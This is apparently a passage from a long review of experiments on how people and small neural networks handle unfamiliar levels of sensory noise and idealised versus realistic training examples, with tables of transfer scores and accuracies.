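| Familiar noise with another thrower, throwers learned one at a time | 0.59 | 0.52 |
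| Familiar noise with another thrower, throwers learned together | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar noise inside the training range | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Unfamiliar noise outside the training range | 0.35 | 0.40 |

### Familiar noise with a different prior

In the first experiment, each person learned two pairings of a thrower with a level of scatter. For example, someone might see tight splashes from the accurate thrower and wide splashes from the inaccurate one. In the transfer phase, one of the throwers produced both tight and wide splashes. The person had seen both levels of scatter before, but only one of them from this thrower.

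One purpose of the experiment was to test whether people had transferred poorly in the octopus task because they had to learn two priors at once. Half of the participants learned one pairing for 200 trials and then the other, while the rest learned both together. Learning the pairings separately made no reliable difference. After exclusions, the two samples contained 96 and 159 people, and scores in both were clearly above 0 and clearly below 1. People typically made about half of the adjustment that their own training behaviour implied.

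This finding depends on the transfer score. Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the raw weights that people gave to tight and wide splashes in the new pairings. People differed so much from each other, even in training, that these differences could easily have hidden the adjustment. The score removes some of them, but if it does so incorrectly, the raw weights show no clear pattern that would support the finding.

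### Noise inside and outside the training range

The second experiment used one thrower and three levels of scatter, with standard deviations of 2.4, 6 and 15 per cent of the screen's width. The interpolation group trained on the lowest and highest levels, and the extrapolation group trained on the lowest and middle levels. Everyone saw all three levels in the transfer phase, so the middle level was new to the interpolation group and the highest was new to the extrapolation group.

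The interpolation group had much higher transfer scores, with medians of 0.85 and 0.84 in the two samples, against 0.35 and 0.40 for the other group. The difference was statistically significant only in the validation sample (p = 0.02, against 0.08 in the discovery sample). But it was about the same size in both samples, and the validation sample was larger (164 people against 75), so the two results agree better than one would expect from the p-values.

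It is less clear how close the interpolation group came to ideal transfer. In the discovery sample, its scores didn't differ reliably from 1, but they were so spread out that a real shortfall could easily have gone unnoticed. The middle half of the group covered a range of 1.04, more than the distance between no transfer and ideal transfer. In the validation sample, the range was 1.39. Lin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.63, too close to 1 to favor either hypothesis much. In their abstract, they describe transfer as suboptimal in both groups, which is a firmer conclusion than these numbers support for interpolation.

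The score becomes unreliable when people give the splashes a weight close to 1, and many of them did. The formula puts the prior's variance at 49 times the noise for a weight of 0.98 and 99 times for a weight of 0.99, so a tiny error in fitting the line doubles the estimate. The denominator of the score also becomes very small. If someone's learned weight is 0.98 and the predicted weight is 0.96, a drop of only 0.02 in the measured weight, from 0.98 to 0.96, moves the score from 0 to 1.

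Lin and colleagues were aware of this, so they limited the influence of extreme weights, removed people with outlying scores and checked that such artefacts were unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But they acknowledge the loss of participants as a shortcoming. They had already excluded 24 of the 99 people in the second experiment's discovery sample, 13 because of a history of neurological or psychiatric disorders and 11 because of poor data.

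The weakness also affected the extrapolation group more than the other group. The extrapolation group trained only on splashes that showed the coin's position accurately, so it had little reason to learn where the coin usually landed. Its training weights were 0.99 and 0.98, and its estimated priors were especially inflated. It may have transferred poorly partly because it had learned less about the prior in training, and not only because the new scatter was outside the training range.

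### How much of the error came from transfer

The median weights in the validation sample allow a rough check that doesn't use the transfer score. At the highest scatter, the ideal weight on the splashes was 0.62. The interpolation group, which had trained on this scatter, gave them 0.87, and the extrapolation group, which had not, gave them 0.93. Both groups gave the splashes far too much weight, and the extrapolation group's error was larger.

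If people used exactly these weights and found the middle of the splashes without error, their typical error at the highest scatter would be 5.9 per cent of the screen's width if they had trained at that level and 6.3 per cent if they had not. The ideal observer's is 5.3 per cent. At the middle level, the extrapolation group's typical error would be 2.6 per cent, the same as the ideal observer's.

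The extrapolation group's error therefore grows by about 3.6 points from the middle level to the highest. The loss of information accounts for 2.7 points, relying too much on the splashes even after matched training for 0.6, and the transfer gap for 0.3. These figures are approximate because medians hide large differences between people. Still, as in the octopus experiments, most of the added error came from the new noise itself, and people weighted their evidence badly even at levels they had practised.

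At the middle level, people who had trained only on the levels above and below weighted the splashes slightly closer to the ideal than people who had trained on that level. The ideal weight was 0.91, and the two groups gave the splashes 0.95 and 0.98, respectively. The difference in error is negligible, but it suggests that training cases can matter for reasons other than how closely they match the test. Practice with very scattered splashes may have taught people to pay attention to the thrower.

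### What people may have learned

Lin and colleagues also compared several models of how people made their guesses. One was Bayesian. In two others, the weight given to the evidence was a linear function of its precision (one divided by its variance), and one of these also included the precision of the prior. In the last model, people store the coin positions they have seen, recall five or 20 of them, and average those, giving more weight to the ones that better fit the splashes. The Bayesian model did best in both experiments on a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters.

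The straight-line models predicted no transfer outside the training range, but people showed some. The models failed largely because their lines were drawn against precision, and on that scale the highest scatter is quite close to the middle one. A line through the ideal weights for the two training levels, 0.98 and 0.91, falls only to 0.90 at the highest scatter, where the ideal weight is 0.62. A line drawn against the scatter itself falls to 0.72, and a learner who used it would get a transfer score of about 0.7. Lin and colleagues did not test this kind of shortcut, so the Bayesian model's success doesn't rule it out.

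The Bayesian model also has a problem, because someone who has learned how the task works and applies Bayes' rule to it should transfer equally well inside and outside the training range, and people didn't. Lin and colleagues propose that people learn an approximation to Bayes' rule that works well near the cases they have practised and worse further away. This is plausible and matches the pattern, but the researchers did not fit a model of this kind to the guesses.

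### The case for lifelong familiarity

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. *How much to trust the senses* (Sato and Kording, 2014) used a visual cue whose colour showed how reliable it was. According to Kiryakova and colleagues, participants first practised 400 times with one prior and both levels of reliability, then 200 times with a new prior and only one of the levels. When the other level returned, without feedback, people immediately gave the cue a different weight than they had under the first prior, which showed that they had combined the new prior with a level of noise they had never seen paired with it.

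Lin and colleagues also count two studies as successes, both with noise that came from low visual contrast. Beierholm and colleagues (2009) had people locate things by sight and sound, and Qamar and colleagues (2013) used the embedded category task, in which a narrow category of tilts sits inside a wide one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that how well people handle new levels of noise depends on whether they have a lifetime of experience with that kind of noise. Everyone has seen things in poor light, and evolution may also have prepared the brain for it, but hardly anyone has spent years looking for coins among scattered dots. People should therefore transfer almost ideally to any level of a familiar kind of noise, including levels outside the training range, but do well with an unfamiliar kind only near the levels they have practised.

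Sato and Kording's result doesn't need this explanation, because people learned what the colours meant in the laboratory, not from a lifetime of experience. They knew the noise levels only from earlier in the same experiment. The same was true in Lin and colleagues' first experiment, where people made about half of the expected adjustment. Part of the disagreement may come from different measures of success. People who immediately change a weight in the right direction pass one test, but they can score well below 1 on another if the change is too small.

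The contrast studies fit the explanation better, but other results with familiar noise do not fit it. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) reports that people underestimate how uncertain they are about where and when sounds occur. If they still do this after a lifetime of locating sounds, familiarity has not taught them how reliable their hearing is.

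### Fainter stripes in the embedded category task

Fazioli and colleagues also studied contrast. They compared autistic and non-autistic people because some theories hold that autistic people combine evidence with prior knowledge differently. In one experiment, 78 people did the embedded category task with striped patches shown for a twentieth of a second. The contrast of the patches varied randomly among seven levels, from almost invisible to strong. Each person did 960 trials on one day and another 960 at least a day later.

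The researchers estimated each person's noise and boundary at every contrast from how often the person answered "narrow" for each category. After exclusions, 27 autistic and 40 non-autistic people remained. Like an ideal observer, both groups moved their boundaries outward as the contrast fell, and they moved them by similar amounts. But the lower the contrast, the further the boundaries were from their ideal positions.

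The paper's printed formula for the ideal boundary appears to have a misplaced square root. With noise of 1°, it gives 17.6° instead of the correct 5.4°, and the error grows rapidly with more noise. The analysis probably used the correct formula, because the researchers removed only two people for having a boundary more than 35° from the ideal, and the printed formula would have excluded far more. The outward movement of the boundaries doesn't depend on the formula.

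Their experiment with a common and a rare category gave a similar result for priors. People favoured the common category more as the contrast fell. They again departed further from the ideal when the evidence was weak, and the size of the departure again did not differ between the two groups.

These experiments show that people adjust to uncertainty from one trial to the next. They don't show transfer to a new level of noise, because all seven contrasts came up throughout the test and Fazioli and colleagues don't report holding any back from practice. But the results are evidence against a strong version of the familiarity explanation. Low contrast is about as familiar as noise can be, and the participants had many trials at every level, yet they adjusted by the wrong amount, though in the right direction. In this task, these errors may have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

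Faint stripes also differ from scattered dots in that most of the uncertainty about them arises in the viewer. The dots are perfectly visible, but how far their middle lies from the octopus or the coin is uncertain. In Kiryakova and colleagues' best-fitting account, people seemed to neglect that uncertainty. People might handle contrast better because they can sense their own noise, whether or not they have a lifetime of practice with it. The hearing study is a problem for this idea too, since uncertainty about where a sound comes from also arises largely in the listener.

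Lin and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with a realistic kind of noise, such as changes in brightness. Good transfer outside the training range would confirm the familiarity explanation's prediction, but it would fit the other explanation equally well. Distinguishing the two would require noise that is unfamiliar and also arises in the viewer, such as the distortion from unusual goggles. Unfamiliar noise would also make the test stricter, because people have seen even the contrasts that were left out of training.

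## Experiments on whether people should train on clear or ambiguous cases

In the octopus experiments, people who practised with widely scattered dots from the first block weighted them about as badly as people who first saw them later. Practising at the test's level of uncertainty apparently doesn't always help much, and in several other experiments people did better on noisy or ambiguous tests after practising on clearer cases.

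### Amplifying a signal and filtering out noise

Dosher and Lu (2005), in *Perceptual learning in clear displays optimizes perceptual expertise*, found that practice on clear images lowered the contrast people needed to judge both clear and noisy images, whereas practice on noisy images brought no improvement on clear ones. Donato, Contillo and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Perceptual Learning of Form–Motion Integration*, describe the task as judging whether a striped patch, either plain or covered by random visual noise, was tilted 8° to the left or right of vertical.

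Dosher and Lu explain this by two skills that a viewer can acquire, amplifying a weak signal and filtering out noise. A simplified version of their model shows where each skill helps. Let *c* be the strength of the signal, *N* the noise in the display and *I* the noise that arises inside the viewer. The viewer amplifies whatever comes in by a factor *g* before the internal noise joins it. The ratio of signal to noise is then

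*g* · *c*/√(*g*²*N*² + *I*²)

A clear display has no noise to filter out (*N* is zero), so filtering has no effect and doubling *g* doubles the ratio. If *N* is five times *I*, raising *g* from 1 to 2 improves the ratio by less than 2 per cent, because the noise in the display grows along with the signal. Filtering out half of that noise would nearly double the ratio.

This explains why noisy practice doesn't help with clear patches, but not why clear practice helps with noisy patches, where amplification is almost useless. People must therefore learn something more from clear patches. Yang, Wu and Li (2014), in *Learning-induced uncertainty reduction in perceptual decisions is task-dependent*, take the results to mean that clear practice also improves the viewer's internal template of the pattern, which lets less noise through.

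*Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli* (Azulai, Shalev and Mevorach, 2024) summarises another proposal, by Lu and colleagues, that people learn by gradually giving more weight to informative signals. On this account, someone who practises on noisy patches learns which signals to ignore, but the noise prevents them from finding the best weights for the useful ones.

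### Later tests with patterns, faces and tones

Yang and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in a categorisation task. They used patterns of 600 dot pairs, and in the two pure types the pairs lined up either along the spokes of a wheel or around its rim. One group of 13 people trained on patterns without noise, in which every pair lay at some angle between the two, and had to say which type the pattern resembled more. Another 13 trained on pure spoke or rim patterns hidden among randomly turned pairs. Each person completed 4,800 training trials over three days, and a computer adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 80 per cent correct.

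The asymmetry appeared again in accuracy. The group that trained on clear patterns improved on both tasks, while the group that trained on noisy patterns improved only on the noisy task. However, the statistical test of this overall result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). A second measure was how sharply people's answers switched from one category to the other as the pattern changed. The switch became sharper in both groups and on both tasks, so by this measure, noisy practice did transfer to clear patterns.

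To reconcile the two measures, Yang and colleagues fitted a model with separate errors for seeing the pattern and for remembering the boundary between the categories. Both kinds of training reduced the error in seeing, but only clear practice reduced the error in remembering the boundary. Clear practice also moved people's boundary closer to the correct 45°. The asymmetry in accuracy may therefore have a simpler cause than noise. The group with noisy patterns trained only on pure spokes and pure rims, so it had no opportunity to learn where one category ends and the other begins.

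Azulai and colleagues tested whether practice on clear faces helps people tell noisy ones apart. They blended photographs of two men in small steps. One group practised deciding which man each noise-free blend resembled more, and another practised telling two fixed blends apart under noise. After three days and 1,800 trials, the researchers measured how much noise people could tolerate on the two fixed faces. Tolerance improved by 27 per cent in the noise-trained group, by 18 per cent in the group trained on clear faces, and by 5 per cent in an untrained group, from taking the test twice. Azulai and colleagues put the transfer at about 70 per cent, the ratio of 18 to 27. Subtracting the untrained group's improvement from both figures lowers it to 62 per cent.

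The groups were small, with nine or ten people each. Azulai and colleagues also dropped nine people who showed no early improvement, seven of whom had been practising on noisy faces. Dropping them makes noisy practice look more effective than it was for everyone who tried it. When all nine were put back, the pattern was similar, but some of the tests became only marginally significant. The experiment also didn't measure performance on clear faces after noisy practice, so it supports only half of the asymmetry. For the other half, Azulai and colleagues cite experiments by Chang and colleagues on depth, motion and orientation, in which practice on noisy displays transferred much less to clear displays than practice on clear displays did to noisy ones.

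It is also unclear whether people can learn to filter noise as a general skill. Chang and colleagues found that practice with noise in one visual task carried over to others. In the study with faces, another group practised on striped patches under similar noise and then did no better on noisy faces than people who had not trained. Donato and colleagues trained ten people for eight sessions on partly random patterns of dot pairs, and they improved on partly random moving dots, which they had not practised. But without an untrained group, the study could not show how much of the improvement came from repeating the test.

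In hearing, one asymmetry runs in the opposite direction, with learning transferring from poorer evidence to richer but not the reverse. Amitay, Zhang and Moore (2012), in *Asymmetric Transfer of Auditory Perceptual Learning*, asked people to pick out which of three tones had a different pitch. The tones lasted either 15 or 100 milliseconds. A short tone carries less information about pitch because it contains fewer cycles of the sound wave. Of the 32 people in the analysis, those who trained on short tones improved on both lengths, while those who trained on long tones improved only on long ones.

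Amitay and colleagues added no noise to the tones, so their result does not directly contradict Dosher and Lu's, and they explain it in much the same way. Nerve cells fire in time with a sound wave, but with some jitter. If practice reduces the jitter, it should help with tones of any length, and a simulation based on this assumption correctly predicted how much people trained on short tones would gain on long ones. People who train on long tones can also learn to average over more cycles of the wave, but this doesn't help with short tones, which end too soon. In both studies, learning transfers when whatever limited people's performance in training also limits it in the test. Which kind of training meets this condition depends on the task, and it is not always training on clear cases.

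"Clear" practice in these experiments could still be difficult. The displays were free of noise, but the adaptive procedures in the studies with dot patterns and faces kept moving people towards items near the category boundary, which are hard to classify. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes a related result in which listeners learned less when the sounds were so different that their answers were nearly always right. They learned well even when the task was very difficult, or impossible because the sounds were identical.

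### Training on idealised cases

Noise-free practice still includes many ambiguous items. In *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning*, Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love (2011) tested the effect of playing down that ambiguity in training. They reported three studies in which some people trained on realistic cases and others on an idealised version of them. In the first two, people learned visual categories, and the researchers idealised the training by changing the feedback and how widely the items varied. All participants then took a test with realistic items. In each study, people who trained on idealised items scored higher than people who trained on items like those in the test.

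In the third study, participants predicted the winners of Major League Baseball games and received feedback after each prediction. Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) reports that one group received the real results, while the other received results the researchers had changed so that the team with more wins overall always won. Both groups then predicted the league's remaining games without feedback. The group trained on the changed results predicted significantly better and came close to a computer model built to make the best predictions.

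Unlike people, standard machine classifiers did not gain from idealised training. Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, attribute this difference to how people retrieve memories. A classifier can weigh every training example when it makes a decision, but they argue that a person recalls only a few relevant cases, partly at random. When they altered the best classifiers to sample from memory in the same limited way, the results matched the human pattern.

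### What random retrieval costs

For the grey shape in the fog, the ideal observer always answers "wolf" and is right 70 per cent of the time. A person who has seen thousands of such shapes, 70 per cent of them wolves, might instead recall one of them at random and name that animal. That person would say "wolf" on 70 per cent of trials and "husky" on 30 per cent, whatever the animal is, and would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent.

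Recalling more cases and going with the majority raises accuracy slowly, to 61 per cent with three memories and 63 per cent with five. More training doesn't help, because a larger store with the same mixture of cases yields the same samples. Giguère and Love therefore say that such a learner can never reach the best possible performance, however long it trains.

In idealised training, the teacher calls every one of those grey shapes a wolf. Every memory of them is then labelled "wolf", so a person who recalls only one still gets 70 per cent right. The false feedback removes the disagreement among memories that made the person's answers vary.

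The same arithmetic makes a person's accuracy fall faster than the ceiling as items become more ambiguous. On an item that is a wolf with probability 0.95, a person who recalls one memory gets 90.5 per cent right, 4.5 points below the ceiling. At 0.7, the shortfall is 12 points. From 0.95 to 0.7, the ceiling falls by 25 points and the person's accuracy by 32.5, even though the person has trained extensively on both kinds of item. An experimenter might mistake the extra 7.5 points for a failure to learn about ambiguous cases, when they come from recalling only one memory.

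*Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling* (Nicholas, Chen and Mattar, 2026) supports the idea that people sample memories as they decide, but suggests that the sampling is less haphazard. The researchers recorded where people looked on a blank screen while making a choice. People's eyes went to the places where they had earlier seen things relevant to the decision, and these glances shaped what they chose. A neural network that had learned to weigh the effort of each retrieval against its expected benefit reproduced both the choices and the eye movements. If people stop retrieving because more memories don't seem worth the effort, the limit may be less fixed than the "immutable bottlenecks" that Giguère and Love describe, and higher stakes might loosen it.

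### Computing the best training set

Giguère and Love chose their idealised cases by intuition. In 2014 Patil, Kopeć and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, calculated them instead. They began with a standard model of how people categorise by comparing a new item with stored examples. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the item's total similarity to the stored examples of each category, where similarity shrinks exponentially with the difference between two items. The model gives the first category as its answer with probability

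(*b* + *S*₁)^*γ* / [(*b* + *S*₁)^*γ* + (*b* + *S*₂)^*γ*]

Here *b* stands for irrelevant memories that favour neither side, and *γ* (gamma) for how much a person retrieves. In a related model that recalls examples one by one, *γ* corresponds to how far ahead one answer must be before the person decides. Patil and colleagues fitted the formula to data from Giguère and Love's participants and got a *γ* of about 4.8. For comparison, they created a learner with practically unlimited retrieval by making *γ* ten times as large. When 60 per cent of the total support favours one category, the learner with the fitted *γ* chooses it about 87 per cent of the time, and the learner with the larger *γ* chooses it virtually always.

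The items were lines, short in one category and long in the other. Near the boundary in the middle, lines of the same length could belong to either category. A computer searched for the 20 training lines that would lead each learner to make the fewest errors on 60 test lines covering the whole range. The table shows the models' predicted accuracy for four training sets. The highest possible accuracy is 78.4 per cent.

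| Training lines | Limited retrieval | Unlimited retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Each category clustered far from the boundary | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Each category spread evenly outwards | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Each category clustered near the boundary | 60.3% | 78.4% |
| Random lines with realistic labels | 66.8% | 73.8% |

The best set for the limited learner keeps the two categories far apart, so that the learner rarely recalls examples from the wrong category when judging a test line. For the unlimited learner, only the closest training line on each side of the boundary matters, and any set that places those two symmetrically is equally good. To make the calculation manageable, Patil and colleagues required every training line to carry the label of its own side of the boundary, so the search did not test whether clean labels help. Only the random set had realistic labels.

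They then gave each of 600 people one of the four sets and tested them without feedback. People who had seen the far clusters or the evenly spread lines did about equally well, and better than the other two groups. People who had seen the near clusters did worst, reliably worse than those who had seen random lines with realistic labels. This result is the most informative because the unlimited learner should do better with near clusters than with random lines, while the limited learner should do worse.

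Patil and colleagues checked that people could see the difference between the near clusters. When shown a line from each cluster side by side, 97 per cent of participants picked the longer one. But the training showed one line at a time in random positions, and someone who can compare two visible lines may still remember their lengths only roughly. Imprecise memories would also make the near clusters hard to tell apart, so the experiment can't fully separate a limit on how many memories people retrieve from a limit on how precise those memories are.

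The last row of the table also qualifies the contrast between people and machines. When trained on random lines instead of the best ones, the unlimited learner loses 4.6 points and the limited learner loses 8.7. With only twenty realistically labelled cases, any learner can easily put the boundary in the wrong place by chance, and idealised labels prevent this. Some of the benefit of idealising in so short an experiment may therefore come from the small sample. A larger sample should remove that part of the benefit and leave the rest.

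### Mammograms and other cases where idealising can fail

In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training* (Hornsby and Love, 2014), participants learned to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that a preliminary study had found relatively unambiguous, and the other trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test with images of all kinds, but it had difficulty with images that were very unlike those in its training.

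The model that Patil and colleagues used would predict both results. When a new image resembles the stored cases, a clean set of memories consistently supports the same answer. When the image resembles none of them, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are both close to zero, the irrelevant memories in *b* dominate, and the answer is nearly a guess. A teacher who removes ambiguous cases to reduce confusion may therefore also remove the only examples from some part of the range. Clean labels on a full range of images would avoid that problem, if someone knows the right label for each one.

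Idealising also assumes that the simplified cases have the same best boundary as the real ones. This holds in Patil and colleagues' task, where the best boundary lies halfway between two symmetrical categories, but in the embedded category task the best boundary depends on how widely the tilts vary. Suppose a teacher reduces the overlap by halving the spread of both categories, to 1.5° and 6°. With noise of 1°, a learner who finds the best boundary for those tilts places it at 2.9° and scores 72.7 per cent on the real tilts. With the right boundary of 5.4°, the learner would score 78.3 per cent. Keeping the real tilts and correcting only the feedback would avoid this error.

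Accuracy also doesn't measure overconfidence. If a certain kind of shadow is a tumour 70 per cent of the time, a person who remembers every such shadow as a tumour will give the best answer but won't remember the other 30 per cent. That person will probably be too confident, which matters when the decision to operate depends on how likely a tumour is, as well as on which answer is more likely.

### The training set and the person

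This complicates the use of a control group to measure the transfer gap, because training matched to the test may not be the best preparation for it. Patil and colleagues predict that the limited learner will reach 66.8 per cent accuracy after matched training, on random lines with realistic labels, and 75.5 per cent after training on the far clusters, which makes the transfer gap minus 8.7 points. People can gain from the mismatch, so a small or negative gap doesn't show that they have a special ability to deal with ambiguity. Their training may simply suit a learner who recalls a few cases at a time.

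The same person could therefore appear robust or fragile on the same ambiguous test, depending on which examples they saw in training. Outside the laboratory, people choose some of those examples for each other. A parent teaching a child the word "dog" is more likely to point at a Labrador than at a distant shape that might be a fox. When an experimenter later tests the child on blurred pictures, nobody can tell how much of the child's accuracy came from such choices. The problem remains even when people and machines train on identical cases. A realistic set with many ambiguous cases puts people at a disadvantage that a classifier with full access to its examples mostly avoids. An idealised set removes much of that disadvantage.

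## Experiments on small neural networks trained from scratch

An experimenter who trains a small neural network from random connection strengths knows every example it has received. If the experimenter also writes the rule that generates the examples, they can compare the network's answers with the ideal observer's. They can easily train fifty copies that differ only in their random starting points, change one feature of the network and train it again, or freeze it and record the activity of every unit. No experiment on people allows all of this. But the results show only what one kind of learner can learn from one kind of training, and people may do the same task differently.

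### Right answers as the only feedback

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained ordinary networks on tasks that psychologists use to study how people handle uncertainty. In one task, two groups of 50 input units encode the position of the same object, much as sight and hearing might. Each unit imitates a nerve cell. It fires more spikes on average the closer the object is to its preferred position, but the number varies randomly from trial to trial. A multiplier called the gain scales the average number of spikes. When the gain is low, the units fire few spikes and the random variation makes the position harder to determine.

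The spikes passed through a hidden layer of 200 simple units to an output, the network's estimate of the position. After each estimate, the training procedure used the true position to adjust the connections. The network received no information about how reliable its inputs were or how certain it should be.

In the restricted version of the training, both groups always had the same gain, either low or high. Orhan and Ma then tested the network on 25 combinations of gains, 23 of which were new. In most of these, one group was more reliable than the other, which had never happened in training. In one demonstration, the network was trained on only 50 examples, and its typical error on the test was 10.9 per cent above the ideal observer's.

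That figure is weak evidence that the network takes reliability into account. If each group's error variance is inversely proportional to its gain, a solver that reads each group as well as possible but ignores reliability, always taking the plain average of the two, would be only about 9 per cent above the ideal over the same 25 combinations. Better evidence comes from trials in which Orhan and Ma made the two groups indicate slightly different positions. The network's estimate moved towards the more reliable group by about the right amount across a 25-fold range in the ratio of the two gains. In Orhan and Ma's main simulations, which used much lower gains and far more training, solvers that ignored reliability did much worse than the networks.

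### Why the rule carried over

Orhan and Ma give two reasons for this success. One is that the rule the network has to learn hardly changes with the noise. When the object could be anywhere, the ideal estimate is approximately

(sum of preferred position × spikes) / (sum of spikes)

with both sums running over all the units in both groups. Suppose the first group fires 40 spikes centred on 10° and the second fires 10 spikes centred on 20°. The estimate is (40 × 10 + 10 × 20)/50, or 12°. The first group gets four-fifths of the weight because it fires four-fifths of the spikes. If both gains fall to a fifth, the groups fire 8 spikes and 2, and the estimate is still 12°. A network that has learned this one formula has no need to measure the noise and look up a weight for it. The people who searched for octopuses had a harder problem, because their best weight depended on a scatter that they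 had to judge for themselves.

The other reason is the network's architecture. Countless rules fit the same fifty examples but give different answers on other inputs, and a network's architecture makes it more likely to learn some of those rules than others. Machine-learning researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. Orhan and Ma say that these biases depend on the details of the network, but they do not identify which details mattered here.

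Most of their restricted training covered both ends of the range, so the tests were interpolation. But in the embedded category task, where a narrow category of tilts sits inside a wide one, they trained the network only at full contrast and tested it at six lower levels. They report that the networks generalised well beyond their training in every task. They also used a stricter measure than accuracy, which compares the probability the network gives each category with the ideal observer's. A network with a badly placed boundary could still have good accuracy, but it would do poorly on this measure.

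Even here the training was not quite uniform, because the total number of spikes varies by chance at any gain, and with inputs of this kind that number determines how much the ideal observer can know. The network was therefore trained on evidence that varied slightly in quality, although only over a narrow range. Its inputs also showed how reliable they were, since weak evidence arrived as fewer spikes.

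Orhan and Ma compared the learning curves of such networks with those of a monkey and six people on the embedded category task, giving each network the same amount of sensory noise. The networks matched the monkey's learning but performed worse than the people throughout. The people had been told about the task and shown examples from each category, so their advantage may reflect instructions as much as learning ability. The comparison also concerns learning speed rather than transfer.

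### Good answers without probabilities

Orhan and Ma also argued that their networks represent uncertainty internally. They froze a hidden layer that had learned to combine two groups of inputs, connected it to a new network with a third group, and trained only the new part. The combined network weighted all three groups nearly ideally. They reasoned that this was possible only if the frozen layer carried information about the reliability of the first two groups.

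Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a layer that just copied its inputs would pass this test, because the new part could work out the reliability from the copied spikes. They also require that, for a layer to count as representing probabilities, a decoder can recover the ideal observer's probabilities from its activity but cannot reconstruct the raw input. Many different spike patterns lead to the same probabilities, so a layer that represents those probabilities doesn't need to distinguish the patterns.

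Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on three of Orhan and Ma's tasks and attached decoders to the hidden layers. In the two tasks without a time element, the decoders could reconstruct the inputs about as well as from a layer that only copied them. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that the networks had reformatted their inputs in a helpful way without computing probabilities.

This is a strict standard, and they acknowledge that a sensible system might keep the raw evidence in case another task needs it. So they also checked whether the probabilities were available in a simple form alongside other information. The results varied by task, with no consistent sign that training had produced such a form.

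The study also had an extrapolation condition, in which performance "degrades mildly" but stays close to the ideal. Only the third task, Kalman filtering, tested the network on noisier inputs than it saw in training. In the other two tasks, which had no time element, the new inputs were clearer than the training inputs. In Kalman filtering, the network tracks a drifting quantity from one noisy reading per step. The ideal observer predicts the next value from its last estimate, then moves part of the way from that prediction to the new reading, moving less when the readings are noisier. Training used noise variances of 0.25 and 0.5, and the test used 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

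A mild fall in performance is weak evidence about whether the network adjusted to the new noise, because using the wrong weight increases the error only slightly in this task. The best long-run weight on a new reading is 0.57 at a noise variance of 0.5 and 0.38 at a variance of 1.25. A solver that kept using 0.57 at the higher variance would have a typical error only about 8 per cent above the ideal.

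In the extrapolation version of the task with two groups of units, the decoders showed that by the end of training the hidden layer still carried the best estimate of the position but had largely lost the information about how certain that estimate should be on each trial. A network can thus give nearly ideal answers under unfamiliar conditions while becoming worse at representing its own uncertainty.

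### A network that can look again

Quax and van Gerven (2018), in *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, built a network that, unlike those above, could gather more evidence before answering. It was recurrent, meaning that its activity at each step depended partly on its activity at the step before, so it could accumulate evidence over time. The task was to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart. The experimenters replaced some of the pixels with random values and drew a fresh pattern of noise at every step. At each step the network either named a digit or took another look, up to a limit of 50 looks. It learned from reward alone, and training gave less weight to later rewards, which discouraged unnecessary looks.

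Quax and van Gerven trained one version of their network on images with 0 and 75 per cent of the pixels replaced and tested it at 0, 50, 75, 88, 94 and 97 per cent. Three of the four new levels were noisier than any in training. At the highest, only 3 per cent of the original pixels remained, compared with 25 per cent at the noisier training level. They report that the network's accuracy remained good at the new levels and that it took more looks as the noise increased. It therefore hadn't learned separate habits for clean images and images with 75 per cent noise. A rule such as "keep looking until one digit is well ahead" would produce this pattern without the network having to measure the noise, because evidence builds up more slowly when the noise is high.

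The result also shows that comparing accuracy alone can be misleading. The added noise mostly made this network slower. An experimenter who allowed it only one look would have found a much steeper fall in accuracy with the same connection strengths. Quax and van Gerven did not calculate how accurate an ideal observer could have been with the same number of looks, so it is not clear how efficiently the network used them.

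When the pattern of noise stayed the same from step to step, the network did not improve with further looks. People do take longer over noisy pictures that don't change. Quax and van Gerven suggest this may be because the brain, unlike their network, has internal noise, and a longer look averages some of it out.

### Adding noise to the computation

Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, added internal noise to recurrent networks and found that it helped them in situations they had not been trained for. Each network had 48 recurrent units. In the noisy version, every unit's activity received a small random disturbance at every step, during and after training. The noise-free version always produced the same activity for the same input.

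The networks were first trained with eight symbols, or cues, each indicating which of two actions was more likely to bring a reward. Four cues favoured the first action, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other four favoured the second action with the same probabilities. On each training trial, a network received a single cue five times in a row, chose an action and received a reward or a penalty. The best policy is always to choose the action that the cue favours, whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so a network could get the highest possible reward in training without learning that some cues are more reliable than others.

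Findling and Wyart then froze the connections and presented sequences of different cues, which often favoured different actions. The ideal observer adds up the logarithms of the odds that the cues give. A cue that favours the first action with probability 0.9 counts for 2.20, and a cue that favours the second action with probability 0.7 counts for 0.85 in the other direction. One cue for the first action and three for the second therefore give a total of 0.35 in favour of the second action, whose probability is 59 per cent.

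This test introduces conflict between cues but, unlike adding fog to a photograph, leaves each cue as reliable as before. Five different cues give the ideal observer much more information than one, so the ceiling on accuracy rises from 75 per cent for a single cue to about 92 per cent for five. A network fails the test if its accuracy does not improve with the extra cues.

The noise-free networks failed in this way, basing their choice on the first cue and ignoring the rest. The table shows the share of correct choices for sequences of five cues. The first two rows are calculated from the cue probabilities, and the others are Findling and Wyart's results.

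| Solver | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Uses only the first cue | 75.0% |
| Counts how many cues favour each action | 89.6% |
| Networks trained with dropout | 84.7% |
| Networks with internal noise | 87.3% |
| Ideal observer | 91.9% |

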